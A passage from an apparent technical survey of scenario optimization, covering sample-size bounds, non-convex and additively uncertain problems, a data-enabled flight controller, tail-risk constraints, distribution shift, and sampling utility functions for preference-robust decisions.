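Bounds based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension take a different route, by extending the supplier argument to infinitely many options. Two options that pass and fail exactly the same scenarios count as one, so what matters is the number of different patterns of passes and failures. The dimension, h, is the largest number of scenarios on which the options can produce all 2^h patterns. If h is finite, the number of patterns on N scenarios grows no faster than N^h, and an infinite set of options behaves like a long finite list. A standard version of the resulting bound is

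Prob{some option passes all N scenarios and has V > ε} ≤ 2 (2eN/h)^h 2^(−εN/2).

With h = 10, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵, it requires about 32,000 scenarios, while a convex problem with ten variables needs 2,942. The comparison is rough because the dimension h need not equal the number of variables. The larger sample also provides a guarantee for every option that passes, not only the optimal one.

Compression can also work when the dimension is infinite. Suppose an ecologist records the species of each insect caught and wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. The decision is the set of species seen so far. If the number of species is unlimited, such sets can pick out any subset of any finite group of species, so the dimension is infinite and the bound based on it gives no guarantee. But one insect of each species is a support list. Campi and colleagues simulated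 the same problem with symbols instead of insects and saw 11 different symbols in 1,000 draws. With β = 10⁻⁶, the next draw is a new symbol with probability at most 7.7%. If all 1,000 draws had been different, the support list would have contained the whole sample and the bound would have been 100%.

The disadvantage of compression is that the user learns the length of the list only after making the decision. The bounds based on M or h, by contrast, can be used to choose N in advance.

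### Finding a short list

In a convex problem, the user usually needs to examine only the active constraints, but in a non-convex problem, a constraint far from the solution can also belong to the support list because it rules out a better decision elsewhere. For example, when the laboratory reserves hour 11, its records of hour 4 belong to the list for this reason.

Campi and colleagues therefore try removing each scenario in the sample, one at a time, and put it back only if the decision changes. This takes N further optimizations, each of which may be slow. For an optimization problem, the result is a list from which no scenario can be removed without changing the decision. A shorter list may exist, but finding the shortest may require trying every combination of scenarios.

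The same procedure works when the user pays a penalty for breaking constraints. Garatti and Campi extend the earlier convex result to this case in *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup*. Every scenario that the solution violates counts towards the complexity, so the user needs to try removing only the others. In a control problem similar to the one above, with 1,000 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁷, they compare five penalty weights. With the highest weight, the solution violates no sampled constraints, the guaranteed deviation is 0.27 and the bound on the violation probability is 3.58%. With a weight ten times lower, the solution violates nine sampled constraints, the deviation falls to 0.16 and the bound rises to 5.36%. With the lowest weight, the deviation is 0.07, but 148 scenarios count towards the complexity and the bound is 22.38%.

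### When only the limits are uncertain

Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, avoid the repeated optimizations for problems with a particular structure. Each scenario imposes q constraints of the form

g_j(x) ≤ b_j(δ) for j = 1, …, q.

The functions g_j may be non-convex, and x may have integer components, but the uncertain parameter affects only the limits b_j. For each j, the lowest limit in the sample makes all the others redundant. At most q scenarios therefore determine the set of permitted decisions, and the user can find them by comparing the sampled limits, without solving the optimization problem.

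Any decision that meets these lowest limits can fail in a new scenario only if that scenario sets an even lower limit. The probability of this is an upper bound on V for every permitted decision, including one from a solver that did not reach the optimum. Finding the q lowest limits is a convex scenario problem with q variables, so the original binomial sum applies with d = q, regardless of how many variables x has. Alternatively, the user can count how many different scenarios supply the lowest limits and apply the 2024 bound to that count.

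Gallo and colleagues test this on the scheduling of four power generators over 24 hours. The problem has 480 variables, 384 of which can only be 0 or 1. Each scenario is one weekday's demand in mainland Spain, and q is 24 because the generators must meet demand in every hour. They solve the problem for 12 overlapping three-month periods, using half the days in each period as scenarios and the other half to estimate the true violation probability.

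Removing scenarios one at a time took 4 hours and 33 minutes on average, while counting the days with the highest demand in at least one hour took half a millisecond. The faster method gave only slightly higher counts. The counts differed when limits on how the generators run forced them to produce more than the highest sampled demand in some hours, which made the demand constraints for those hours irrelevant. The estimated violation probability was below both bounds in every period. Gallo and colleagues chose short periods so that the days would come from roughly the same distribution, but demand on neighbouring days is still dependent, whereas the theorem assumes independence.

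They also use the count to reduce the amount of data needed. For ε = 10% and β = 10⁻⁶, the binomial sum with d = 24 requires 533 days. Their incremental method starts with fewer days and counts how many of them set an hourly maximum. If the count is low enough for that sample size, the method stops and solves the scheduling problem once. Otherwise, it adds more days and counts again. The guarantee is the same as with 533 days, but in 100 runs the method never needed more than 376 days.

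## A controller designed on sampled disturbances: rare and large violations

A flight controller makes a new plan several times a second, and each plan can be a scenario program. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) built such a controller in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* and tested it on a simulated Boeing 747. The controller moves the elevator and throttle to make the aircraft's speed and climb rate follow target values without crossing fixed limits.

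### How the controller plans

A predictive controller plans a short way ahead, carries out only the first step, then plans again with the latest measurements. Most such controllers predict with a mathematical model of the aircraft. A data-enabled controller instead uses a recording of how the aircraft responded to varied inputs. If the system is linear and noise-free and the inputs varied enough, every possible trajectory is a weighted sum of segments of the recording.

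The controller therefore has to choose weights that make the weighted segments match the last 20 steps of the flight. The continuation of those weighted segments is the plan for the next 20 steps. A recording of 1,000 steps contains 961 overlapping segments of 40 steps, so the problem has 961 variables.

Sensor noise makes the predictions inexact, so a plan that runs along a limit will often cross it. To allow for this, Zieglmeier and colleagues first fly the aircraft with the ordinary controller. At each step they record the prediction error, which is the measured output minus the predicted one, and they store 400 of these errors. A scenario is a sequence of 20 errors drawn at random from the store, one for each step of the plan. With y_k for the predicted output at step k and s_k⁽ⁱ⁾ for the k-th error in scenario i, the program is

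minimize tracking error + control effort + penalties on the weights, subject to y_k + s_k⁽ⁱ⁾ within the limits for every k and i.

This formula averages the tracking error over the scenarios. If the errors are so large that no plan meets every constraint, the controller widens the limits as little as possible.

The scenario theorem assumes independent errors, but errors close together in time may be correlated. Zieglmeier and colleagues found no noticeable correlation for the aircraft. In a second test, with two connected water tanks, they found some correlation, so they stored only every third error.

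### Measured violations and the guarantee

The table compares the ordinary controller with the scenario version. Tracking error is the root-mean-square distance from the target. For the aircraft, the first number is for speed and the second for climb rate.

| Test | Violations, ordinary | Violations, scenario | Tracking error, ordinary | Tracking error, scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, far from limits | 0 | 0 | 1.04 / 0.68 | 1.04 / 0.65 |
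| Aircraft, at the limits | 82 | 0 | 0.74 / 0.35 | 1.08 / 0.80 |
| Aircraft, changing noise | 97 | 11 | 2.27 / 1.95 | 2.46 / 2.02 |
| Tanks, far from limits | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Tanks, at the limits | 397 | 40 | 2.71 | 0.66 |

When the targets lay at the limits, the scenario controller avoided all 82 violations by staying further from the limits, but its error in climb rate more than doubled. With the tanks, it reduced violations from 397 to 40 and also tracked better. The tanks are nonlinear, so the ordinary controller's predictions are consistently off in one direction. The scenario controller corrects this offset by averaging the sampled errors in its cost function, which the ordinary controller cannot do. Some of the reduction in violations may therefore come from this correction and not from the sampled constraints.

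The theorem covers none of these runs. For ε = 10% and β = 10⁻⁶, the explicit sample-size formula gives 19,497 scenarios for the aircraft and 3,797 for the tanks, but Zieglmeier and colleagues used 50 and 20 in the main tests. When there are fewer scenarios than variables, the binomial sum equals 1, so it provides no guarantee.

Much of the gap comes from counting 961 variables. The errors affect the plan only through 80 limits, an upper and a lower one for each of two outputs at each of 20 steps, and only the most extreme sampled error matters for each limit. Gallo and colleagues studied problems in which only the limits are uncertain, and their result allows 80 to replace 961 in the formula, which reduces the requirement to 1,877 scenarios. The original theorem also assumes that the cost does not depend on the sample, but here the sampled errors enter the cost. Gallo and colleagues' bound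 still applies because it holds for every permitted plan, whatever the cost.

Under the theorem, a plan also fails if any of its 20 steps crosses a limit, but the aircraft carries out only the first step. At a single step, a new draw from the store exceeds the largest of 50 earlier draws with probability at most 1/51, or about 2%. This helps explain why the controller worked well with so few scenarios.

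A more serious limitation is that the guarantee applies only to errors drawn from the 400 stored ones, because the scenarios come from that store. A user could bring the violation probability under that distribution to zero without any sampling, by guarding against the largest and smallest stored error at every step. But the user wants to know about the next error in flight. If that error is drawn independently from the same distribution as the stored ones, the 400 errors can themselves serve as scenarios for a single step. The stored range has four limits, so the binomial sum with d = 4 shows, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, that the next error falls outside the range with probability at most 5.2%.

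### The size of a violation

A violation counts the same whether an aircraft exceeds its climb-rate limit by 0.1 or 50 feet per second. Expected shortfall takes the size into account. It is the average of the costs above the value at risk, which is the cost that a decision exceeds with probability ε. With N sampled costs, one can estimate expected shortfall by averaging the k largest.

Arastou, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario-Based Approach for Stochastic Economic Model Predictive Control*, put a limit on this average in a controller for the water network of Richmond in Yorkshire. The controller plans 30 hours of pumping without knowing the price of electricity. Minimizing the average cost alone could lead to a plan that is occasionally very expensive. If L₍₁₎(u) ≥ L₍₂₎(u) ≥ … are the sampled electricity costs of plan u in descending order, the added constraint is

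(L₍₁₎(u) + … + L₍k₎(u)) / k ≤ M.

They used 2,000 price scenarios and k = 2. Since the two most expensive scenarios depend on the plan, a direct formulation needs a constraint for each of the 1,999,000 pairs. A standard reformulation replaces these with one extra variable t and 2,000 variables λ_i:

t + (λ₁ + … + λ_N)/k ≤ M, where λ_i ≥ L_i(u) − t and λ_i ≥ 0.

At the best choice of t, the left-hand side equals the average of the k largest costs.

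Every scenario affects the average cost and therefore the solution, so the usual count of support constraints doesn't help here. Arastou and colleagues instead count the scenarios that are among the k most expensive for at least one permitted plan. A new scenario that costs more than M under the chosen plan also costs more than the k-th largest sampled cost, so it would join this group. The complexity theorem applies to the probability of joining, which is an upper bound on the probability of a cost above M.

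Arastou and colleagues found the scenarios in the group by trying random plans, which can miss some. In one comparison, a coarse search found 23 scenarios and gave a bound of 3.1%, while a finer search found 31 and gave 3.7%. They used the coarser settings for the water network and obtained bounds between 2.5% and 4.5% at each time step. They call the guarantees approximate, and the true bounds may be somewhat higher.

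The constraint kept the sampled shortfall below M throughout but raised the total cost. The guarantee still limits only the probability that the cost exceeds M, not the size of the excess, because the constraint applies to the sampled average. If one price in a million is a thousand times the normal level, 2,000 scenarios will almost never include it, and the true expected shortfall could be far above M. Similarly, a decision could be disastrous under a utility function that nobody sampled.

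A limit on the true expected shortfall would be stricter than a chance constraint. If the worst 1% of costs average at most M, then no more than 1% of costs can exceed M. But Nemirovski (2012) points out in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* that estimating the expected shortfall by simulation is impractical when ε is very small.

### One failure in a million

Ordinary scenario programs have the same difficulty. With ten variables and β = 10⁻⁵, guaranteeing a violation level of one in a million requires about 29.5 million scenarios. A better proof could not reduce this number much, since N has to grow in proportion to 1/ε. Nemirovski considers such low violation levels irrelevant in finance but essential in engineering.

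Nemirovski and Shapiro's answer is to sample from a more spread-out distribution, in which extreme disturbances are common. If a decision withstands most of these exaggerated disturbances, it should withstand nearly all real ones. The method needs considerable structure to make this rigorous:

- The constraint must have the form w₀(x) + δ₁w₁(x) + … + δ_m w_m(x) ∈ Q, where Q is a closed convex set and each w_j is linear in x, apart from a constant. The disturbances δ_j must therefore enter linearly too.
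- The disturbances must have mean zero, and the user must know a normal distribution that dominates theirs. This means that every convex function has at least as high an average under the normal distribution. For a single disturbance between −1 and 1, a normal distribution with variance π/2 is enough.

Let η be a draw from the dominating distribution, and let z(ε) be the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. For ε ≤ 1%, the theorem states that if

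P{w₀(x) + c(η₁w₁(x) + … + η_m w_m(x)) ∈ Q} ≥ 3/4, with c = 1.8 z(ε),

then x violates the original constraint with probability at most ε. For ε = 10⁻⁶, z is 4.75 and c is about 8.6. The user therefore draws normal disturbances, multiplies them by 8.6 and solves an ordinary scenario program that only has to achieve a violation level of 25%.

The required sample size no longer depends on ε. A smaller ε instead increases the multiplier, but only slowly. Nemirovski gives the formula N ≥ 5d ln d + 4 ln(1/β), which requires 162 scenarios for ten variables and β = 10⁻⁵. The binomial sum at a violation level of 25% requires only 108.

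The solution can be much more cautious than necessary. Suppose a single normally distributed disturbance must not exceed a limit. A limit 4.75 standard deviations from the mean would give a failure probability of one in a million. If three quarters of the disturbances must stay within the limit even after being multiplied by 8.6, the limit must be 5.8 standard deviations from the mean, which gives a failure probability of about four in a billion. Nemirovski says of a similar example that the method cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁶ from one of 10⁻¹⁶.

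The flight controller's constraints have the required form, since the errors are added to the predictions. But its designers wanted to avoid assumptions about the distribution of the errors. The 400 stored errors alone cannot show that a particular normal distribution dominates the real one, because they contain almost no information about events with a probability of one in a million.

### When the disturbances change

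In the aircraft test with changing noise, the scenario controller started with an empty store and kept the 50 most recent errors. The noise fell to a quarter of its initial level, then doubled, and finally a steady wind began. Violations rose after the noise increased and again after the wind began, each time until the stored errors reflected the new conditions. A smaller store adapts faster, but it must hold at least as many errors as there are scenarios. Zieglmeier and colleagues have no guarantee for this version, because the errors do not come from a single distribution.

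Even in constant conditions, part of the prediction error depends on the weights the controller chooses. The scenario controller chooses different weights from the ordinary controller that filled the store, so its errors may have a different distribution. *Performative Scenario Optimization* addresses this problem, with a bound that applies to the distribution under the old decision.

When the scenario distribution changes, the violation probability rises by at most τ if no event's probability changes by more than τ. For example, if τ = 2%, a decision with a 1% violation probability would then fail at most 3% of the time. If instead no scenario becomes more than r times as likely, the violation probability increases by at most a factor of r. Determining τ or r requires information beyond the old scenarios.

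*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes this difficulty in power grids. Operators use a quick model to decide which possible equipment failures they can skip checking in detail, and a conformal threshold based on past data is supposed to limit how often they skip a dangerous one. As the load drifted away from past levels, the guarantee failed for both a fixed threshold and one that adapted over time. Reweighting the past data could correct for the shift if one knew how much the likelihood of each case had changed, but this is unknown because the grid's controller changes the operating conditions. The proposed remedy is to calibrate on a fresh sample drawn under the new conditions.

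### Guarding against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization handles an unknown distribution more directly. The user specifies a set of distributions, called an ambiguity set, and looks for a decision that performs acceptably under all of them. If the set contains the true distribution with confidence 1 − β, the decision's guarantee holds under that distribution with the same confidence.

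Garatti and Campi describe three ways to build such a set from data. The first includes every distribution whose moments, such as the mean and variance, are close to their estimates. The second includes every distribution within a certain distance of the observed data. The third uses the confidence regions of statistical tests. Sets based on moments are the easiest to compute with, but they discard information, so the solution generally doesn't converge to the true optimum as the data accumulate.

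In their account, the main advantage of an ambiguity set is that it works with any measure of risk. For example, a user can minimize the expected cost and bound its difference from the sample average, which the scenario approach does not do. But building a good ambiguity set is only practical if the uncertain quantity is simple enough, and a set large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence can make the solution too cautious.

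The scenario approach needs only the constraint that each observation imposes, not a description of the uncertain quantity. Garatti and Campi give the example of a model that predicts how patients in cardiac arrest will respond to a defibrillator shock. Each scenario is a patient's heart trace. A useful set of distributions over all possible traces would be very hard to specify, but the decision consists of a few numbers. They also point out that the scenario bounds hold for every distribution and are still tight.

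Neither method automatically protects against a change in the distribution. An ambiguity set built from last year's data covers the uncertainty about last year's distribution. To cover next year's as well, the user has to enlarge the set, which again requires judging how much conditions might change, but at least the user can state that judgement explicitly as the set's size. Nemirovski and Shapiro's method offers some of the same protection, because its guarantee covers every distribution that the chosen normal distribution dominates.

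### Distance from the worst-case optimum

A small violation probability also gives little information about how far the scenario solution's objective value is from the robust optimum. In the earlier example where one scenario in a million requires x ≥ 1,000,000, the scenario solution is almost always zero. This solution satisfies the constraint in nearly every scenario, but its objective value is a million below the robust optimum.

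In *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013), Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros find conditions that rule this out. They combine a bound on the size of the worst violation with results on how much the optimal cost changes when the constraints shift slightly. A simple version of the reasoning needs two facts about the problem:

- A decision that violates its constraints with probability at most ε never violates any of them by more than some known amount h.
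- There is a decision x₀ that satisfies every constraint with a margin to spare, so f(x₀, δ) ≤ −s for every δ, with s > 0.

Now take a weighted average of the scenario solution x̂ and x₀, giving x₀ the weight h/(h + s). Because f is convex in x, its value at this average is at most

(s × h − h × s)/(h + s) = 0

for every δ. The average is therefore a robust decision. If the cost is convex too,

robust optimum − c(x̂) ≤ (h/(h + s)) × (c(x₀) − c(x̂)).

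If h is a tenth of s, the cost of the scenario solution x̂ is below that of the robust optimum by at most one eleventh of c(x₀) − c(x̂).

The amount h depends on the problem. Suppose the uncertain parameter δ consists of m numbers, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and f changes by at most L times the largest change in any of them. A large violation at one value of δ then implies smaller violations at all nearby values, which together have a substantial probability. This gives h = Lε^(1/m). With one uncertain number and ε = 10⁻⁶, h is a millionth of L. With ten uncertain numbers, it is a quarter of L, so even this small violation probability gives only a weak bound on the cost. In the example with x ≥ 1,000,000, the rare requirement has no milder requirements around it, so no useful h exists.

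Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros leave finding good values of h for particular classes of problem to future work. They extend their bounds to some nonconvex problems with yes-or-no decisions.

### Solving, testing and repeating

When a scenario program is too large to solve quickly, Calafiore's repetitive scenario design solves smaller ones until a solution passes a test. In the practical version, a solution passes if it violates at most a share ε′ of fresh scenarios, where ε′ is somewhat below ε. Testing takes little computation because it only involves checking constraints.

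Calafiore (2016), in *Foundations and Recent Developments in Scenario Optimization*, works through an example with 11 variables. The task is to find ten successive inputs that bring an uncertain system close to a target state without using too much energy. For ε = 0.5% and β = 10⁻¹², a single scenario program needed 10,440 scenarios and took 2,790 seconds to solve. The repetitive method used 2,000 scenarios for each attempt and 63,000 for each test, with ε′ = 0.35%. The theory bounds the expected number of attempts at 9.64. Over 100 runs, the method averaged 1.27 attempts and 224 seconds, and never needed more than four attempts.

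Each attempt uses 65,000 scenarios in total, over six times as many as the single program. The method therefore suits users who can simulate scenarios quickly but have a slow solver. It does not help users who have only a limited number of recorded observations. Very small violation levels also still require very large samples, with millions needed to test for one failure in a million.

*Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) addresses recurring tasks, such as planning a robot's path around moving obstacles. Its algorithm uses earlier rounds to choose the number of scenarios, N, for the next one. It assumes that the violation probability follows the beta distribution of a fully supported problem, with an unknown number θ in place of d. After each round, it measures the solution's violation probability and updates its estimate of θ. It then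 picks the smallest N that keeps the violation probability below ε with the desired confidence.

Berger and Jungers prove that if the same number of scenarios always determines the solution, θ converges to that number and N eventually stays within one of the best sample size. They have no proof for other problems. In their experiments, they aimed for a violation probability of at most 10% in 90% of rounds. The algorithm missed this target on one of Garatti and Campi's 400-variable problems, the one in which a large shift occasionally affects all the coordinates at once. The number of support constraints varies widely there, so a single θ describes it badly.

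In the path-planning test, the algorithm met the target with 200 variables and nonconvex constraints. It also met it when the obstacles' distribution moved steadily, after Berger and Jungers gave recent rounds more weight. When the violation probability has no simple formula, they estimate it from 10,000 fresh scenarios drawn from the current distribution, which keeps the error to at most 2.5 percentage points with near certainty, so using fewer scenarios in the optimization still depends on having plenty for testing.

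## Sampling utility functions that fit stated preferences

In the problems so far, the uncertain parameter was demand, wind or sensor noise. It can also be a person's preferences. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) consider the agency that allocates housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. More than 66,000 people there are homeless on any given night, and only 22,769 units became available in a year. Allocation policies differ in fairness, efficiency and interpretability. The agency's policy-makers can say which of two policies they prefer, but find it very hard to state exactly how much each attribute matters to them.

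A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Preference robust optimization is a way to decide when this function is only partly known. Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra (2015), in *Robust Decision Making using a General Utility Set*, credit the model to Armbruster and Delage and to an earlier paper by Hu and Mehrotra. The analyst collects every utility function that fits the person's stated preferences, which gives the elicited set U, and then solves

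maximize over x the minimum of u(x) over all u in U.

If the outcome of a decision x is uncertain, u(x) is the expected utility of that decision. The problem is a robust program in which the utility functions are the disturbances.

### How answers cut down the set

Suppose each housing policy has a score on m attributes, and its utility is a weighted sum of the scores. The unknown is then the list of weights, w. If the agency prefers policy a to policy b, the weighted sum for a must be at least as large as the one for b:

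w₁a₁ + … + w_m a_m ≥ w₁b₁ + … + w_m b_m.

Every list of weights that breaks this inequality drops out. The boundary of each cut is flat, so the remaining set is a polyhedron.

The utility of money is usually curved, and the questions compare a guaranteed amount with a gamble. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $1,000 at 1. Suppose the person is risk-averse and no extra dollar is worth more than twice the average dollar. The utility of $500 then lies between 0.5 and 1, and the possible range is narrower at every other amount. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) proposes asking about the amount with the widest range and setting the odds so that either answer halves that range. Here the choice would be between a guaranteed $500 and a 75% chance of $1,000. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.75, so the utility of $500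 is between 0.75 and 1 if the person takes the money and between 0.5 and 0.75 if they gamble.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under moderate conditions and assuming the person never answers wrongly, the set of utility functions that fit the answers eventually shrinks to the true function. One mistaken answer can permanently exclude the true function, so Vayanos and colleagues allow a limited amount of error in the answers, which leaves a larger set.

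### How cautious the worst case is

Surveys typically stop at around ten questions to avoid tiring people, and that is often too few to determine a utility function. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that when utilities are weighted sums, any method based on pairwise choices needs, in the worst case, a number of questions at least proportional to m log(1/e) to estimate the utility of every option to within e. Each question has at most three answers (the first option, the second or indifference), so q questions can distinguish at most 3^q cases. If there are more distinct lists of weights than that, two of them produce the same answers, and the estimate must be wrong for at least one.

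Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, measured how quickly the set shrinks in one simulated case. They generated the answers from a known utility function with values between 0 and 1, while the method assumed only that the function never decreases. They recorded the widest range of utilities the set still allowed at any outcome. They also used a central function from the set as an estimate and recorded its largest error.

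| Questions | Widest remaining range | Largest error of the central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.191 |
| 30 | 0.592 | 0.117 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.293 | 0.054 |

After ten questions, the utility of at least one outcome could still be almost anything. After 50, the central estimate is off by at most 0.056, but someone deciding for the worst case has to allow for a range more than seven times as wide. The set of utility functions that fit the answers shrinks faster if the analyst knows something about the function's shape, for example that the person is risk-averse.

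Hu and colleagues prove that as the set of utility functions grows steadily from U₁ to a larger set U₂ that contains it, the best achievable worst-case utility falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The worst case for any fixed decision falls at a constant rate, but the decision-maker can switch to a decision whose worst case falls more slowly. When the set shrinks instead, equal reductions improve the worst case more as the set gets smaller, so the first few questions may do little to improve it.

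Zhang and colleagues reduce the caution by shrinking the set towards the central function before taking the worst case. One parameter controls how far the set shrinks. In a portfolio problem with ten market indices, the best worst-case utility rose roughly linearly as they lowered the parameter. They acknowledge that the smaller set may exclude the true utility function. The user also can't tell from the parameter what share of the original set the decision no longer covers.

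*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (2024) does provide a guarantee, but its method requires a record of past decisions that reveal preferences, which the housing agency does not have. The method learns a set of possible objectives from those decisions, optimizes for the worst case in that set, and bounds how far the result can be from optimal.

### Drawing functions from the elicited set

A scenario program can cover most of the elicited set instead of all of it, but it needs random draws from the set. Analysts already use such draws for other purposes. *A Generalized Sampling Approach for Multilinear Utility Functions Given Partial Preference Information* draws from all the utility functions in a given family that satisfy a person's stated constraints, to see how much a recommendation depends on what the person left unspecified. Its example is choosing a site for a coal-fired power plant.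 *PREF-XAI* (2026) asks users to rank a few rules that explain a machine-learning model's output, then draws 10,000 lists of weights compatible with the ranking. One version of the method presents every rule that ranks first under at least one of these lists.

For linear weights, a common way to draw is the hit-and-run algorithm, which Tervonen and colleagues applied to this problem in *Hit-And-Run enables efficient weight generation for simulation-based multiple criteria decision analysis* (2013):

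1. Find a list of weights strictly inside the polyhedron by solving a linear program.
2. Pick a random direction and find where the line through the current point leaves the polyhedron on each side.
3. Move to a uniformly random point on the segment between those two exits, then go back to step 2.

In the long run, the points spread uniformly over the polyhedron. The linear program in step 1 also checks the person's answers. If it finds no suitable point, no weighted sum fits everything the person said, as *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) explains.

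The scenario theorems need independent draws, but successive points lie close together. According to van Valkenhoef's *hitandrun-package*, the points are correlated, and a uniform sample takes on the order of n³ steps in n dimensions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nine weights that add up to one have eight free dimensions, and 8³ is 512, so an analyst could keep one point in every 512, or in a larger multiple of 512 to be safer, and treat the kept points as independent. At a spacing of 512, 581 draws take about 300,000 steps, which is manageable because each step needs only the two ends of a segment. The confidence 1 − β does not account for any remaining dependence.

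### The sampled program and its guarantee

Let P be a probability distribution over the elicited set. Draw N functions u₁, …, u_N independently from P and solve

maximize t subject to u_i(x) ≥ t for i = 1, …, N.

The solution is a decision x̂ and a floor t̂, the lowest utility that any sampled function assigns to x̂. A utility function violates its constraint if it assigns x̂ a utility below t̂. The 2008 theorem therefore guarantees, with confidence 1 − β, that at most a share ε of the elicited set violates the constraint, where the share is measured under P, which the analyst chooses. This guarantee is derived here from the scenario theorems and is not a result from the preference literature.

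The theorem requires the set of permitted decisions to be convex and each utility function to be concave in x, meaning that it has diminishing returns. Every sample is feasible because lowering t far enough satisfies every constraint, so the binomial sum does not need the extra term for infeasible samples.

With m linearly weighted attributes, one can describe a decision by its m scores. If the achievable scores form a convex set, the variables are these scores and t, so d = m + 1. Nine attributes give d = 10, and for ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁵ the theorem requires 581 draws. If the weights always add up to one, raising all nine scores and t by the same amount does not affect any sampled constraint, so the support rank is nine and the requirement falls to 547.

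The number of draws does not depend on how complicated the utility functions are, because d counts only the decision variables and the floor. A curve with 100 adjustable points is harder to sample than a list of nine weights, but it does not require more draws. A risk-averse investor with ten assets has nine free proportions, since all ten must add up to one. With the floor, that makes d = 10, so 581 draws are again enough.

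Some people are risk-averse about gains but take risks to avoid losses, which gives an S-shaped utility function. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) ask a person questions to learn about this function and about how the person distorts probabilities, then take the worst case over both. S-shaped functions are not concave, so a sampled version would need the theorems for non-convex problems.

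A list of housing policies is not a convex set either. If the agency is willing to choose a policy by lottery, it can achieve any average of the policies' scores, and these averages form a convex set. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) uses lotteries in the same way for other discrete choices. If a lottery is unacceptable, the bound for finite lists applies, and 315 draws are enough for 100 policies at the same ε and β.

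Sampling is often unnecessary just to make the worst case computable. When the utility is a weighted sum and linear constraints describe the achievable scores, the full worst-case problem is a linear program. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) describes how Hu and Mehrotra also reached a linear program for curved functions, by approximating the limits on them with straight pieces. The main reason to sample in such cases is that the full worst case is too cautious.

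The difference can be large. Suppose a policy scores 1 on eight attributes and 0 on the ninth, and the agency has not answered any questions, so the elicited set contains every list of nonnegative weights that sum to one. In the full worst case, all the weight is on the ninth attribute and the policy's rating is 0. But if P is uniform, the ninth weight exceeds one half in only (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, of the set. The policy's rating is at least 0.5 in the other 99.6%. The lowest of 581 sampled ratings has a median of 0.43.

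Like the sampled program, *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) treats the utility function as random. It uses samples to build a set of possible distributions for that function and optimizes for the worst distribution in the set, whereas the sampled program sets a lower bound that holds for most of the functions.

### Controlling the caution with N and k

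As with the strip, a larger N makes the decision more cautious, and the floor approaches the worst case over all the functions that P can produce. The analyst can make the decision less cautious by discarding the k draws that hold the floor down.

With ten variables, 581 draws with none dropped guarantee a violation level of 5% at β = 10⁻⁵. Under the conditions on discarding given earlier, the 2011 theorem provides the same guarantee for 2,000 draws with 27 dropped, or 10,000 draws with about 290 dropped. Dropping draws raises the floor, but each dropped draw is a set of preferences that fits everything the person said.

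After solving the program, the analyst can count the functions that support the floor. If only three of the 581 do, the wait-and-judge theorem lowers the bound from 5% to about 3.7%. The analyst can also use these functions to choose the next question, because the floor can rise if an answer rules them out. After asking it, the analyst should draw a fresh sample, since the old one influenced the choice of question.

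### A rare but strong aversion

Suppose x is the amount of some activity, between 0 and 1, and the person's utility is

u(x) = 2√x − θx.

The first term is a benefit with diminishing returns, and θ measures how much the person dislikes each unit. The stated preferences leave θ uncertain. Under P, θ is uniform between 0 and 1 with probability 0.99, and uniform between 9 and 10 with probability 0.01. For now, we assume that utilities for different values of θ are directly comparable.

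If θ is at most 1, the best choice is x = 1, with utility 2 − θ. If θ is larger, the best choice is x = 1/θ², with utility 1/θ. For any positive x, utility falls as θ rises, so the highest θ sets the floor. In the full worst case, θ is 10, which gives x = 0.01 and a floor of 0.1.

The probability that all fifty draws miss the upper range is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. In that case, the sampled program's solution is x = 1, with a floor just above 1 in a typical sample. If the true θ lies in the upper range, the person's utility at x = 1 is between −7 and −8. It takes 459 draws to reduce the probability of missing the upper range to below 1%. A single draw from that range lowers x to about 0.01 and the floor to about 0.1.

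The guarantee holds even when the sample misses the upper range. Because one draw sets the floor, the formula (1 − ε)^N applies, so 50 draws give 92% confidence that at most 5% of the set rates the decision below the floor. In samples that miss the upper range, the share rating the decision below the floor averages about 3% and consists of the upper range and the small part of the lower range above the highest draw.

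The cautious decision, x = 0.01, also has a large drawback, because its average utility over P, including the upper range, is only 0.19, compared with 1.41 for x = 1. Whether to accept that loss depends on how bad a utility of −8 is, which the violation level does not measure.

Discarding draws can reverse the effect of a large sample. About ten of 1,000 draws come from the upper range, so if the analyst decided beforehand to drop the 20 draws with the highest θ, the solution would almost always go back to x = 1. The analyst could still be more than 99.9999% confident that the decision's utility falls below the floor for no more than 5% of the set.

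### Putting utilities on a common scale

The sampled program compares the rating under one utility function with the rating under another. Preferences alone do not determine how to make this comparison, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the choices it predicts.

But these changes can alter the decision. Suppose the two candidate functions are u₁ = x and u₂ = 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1. The lower of the two utilities is highest at x = 0.5. Multiplying u₂ by ten moves the best x to 10/11, because u₂ is then the lower one only when x is above 10/11. Subtracting 1 from the original u₂ instead moves the best x to 0.

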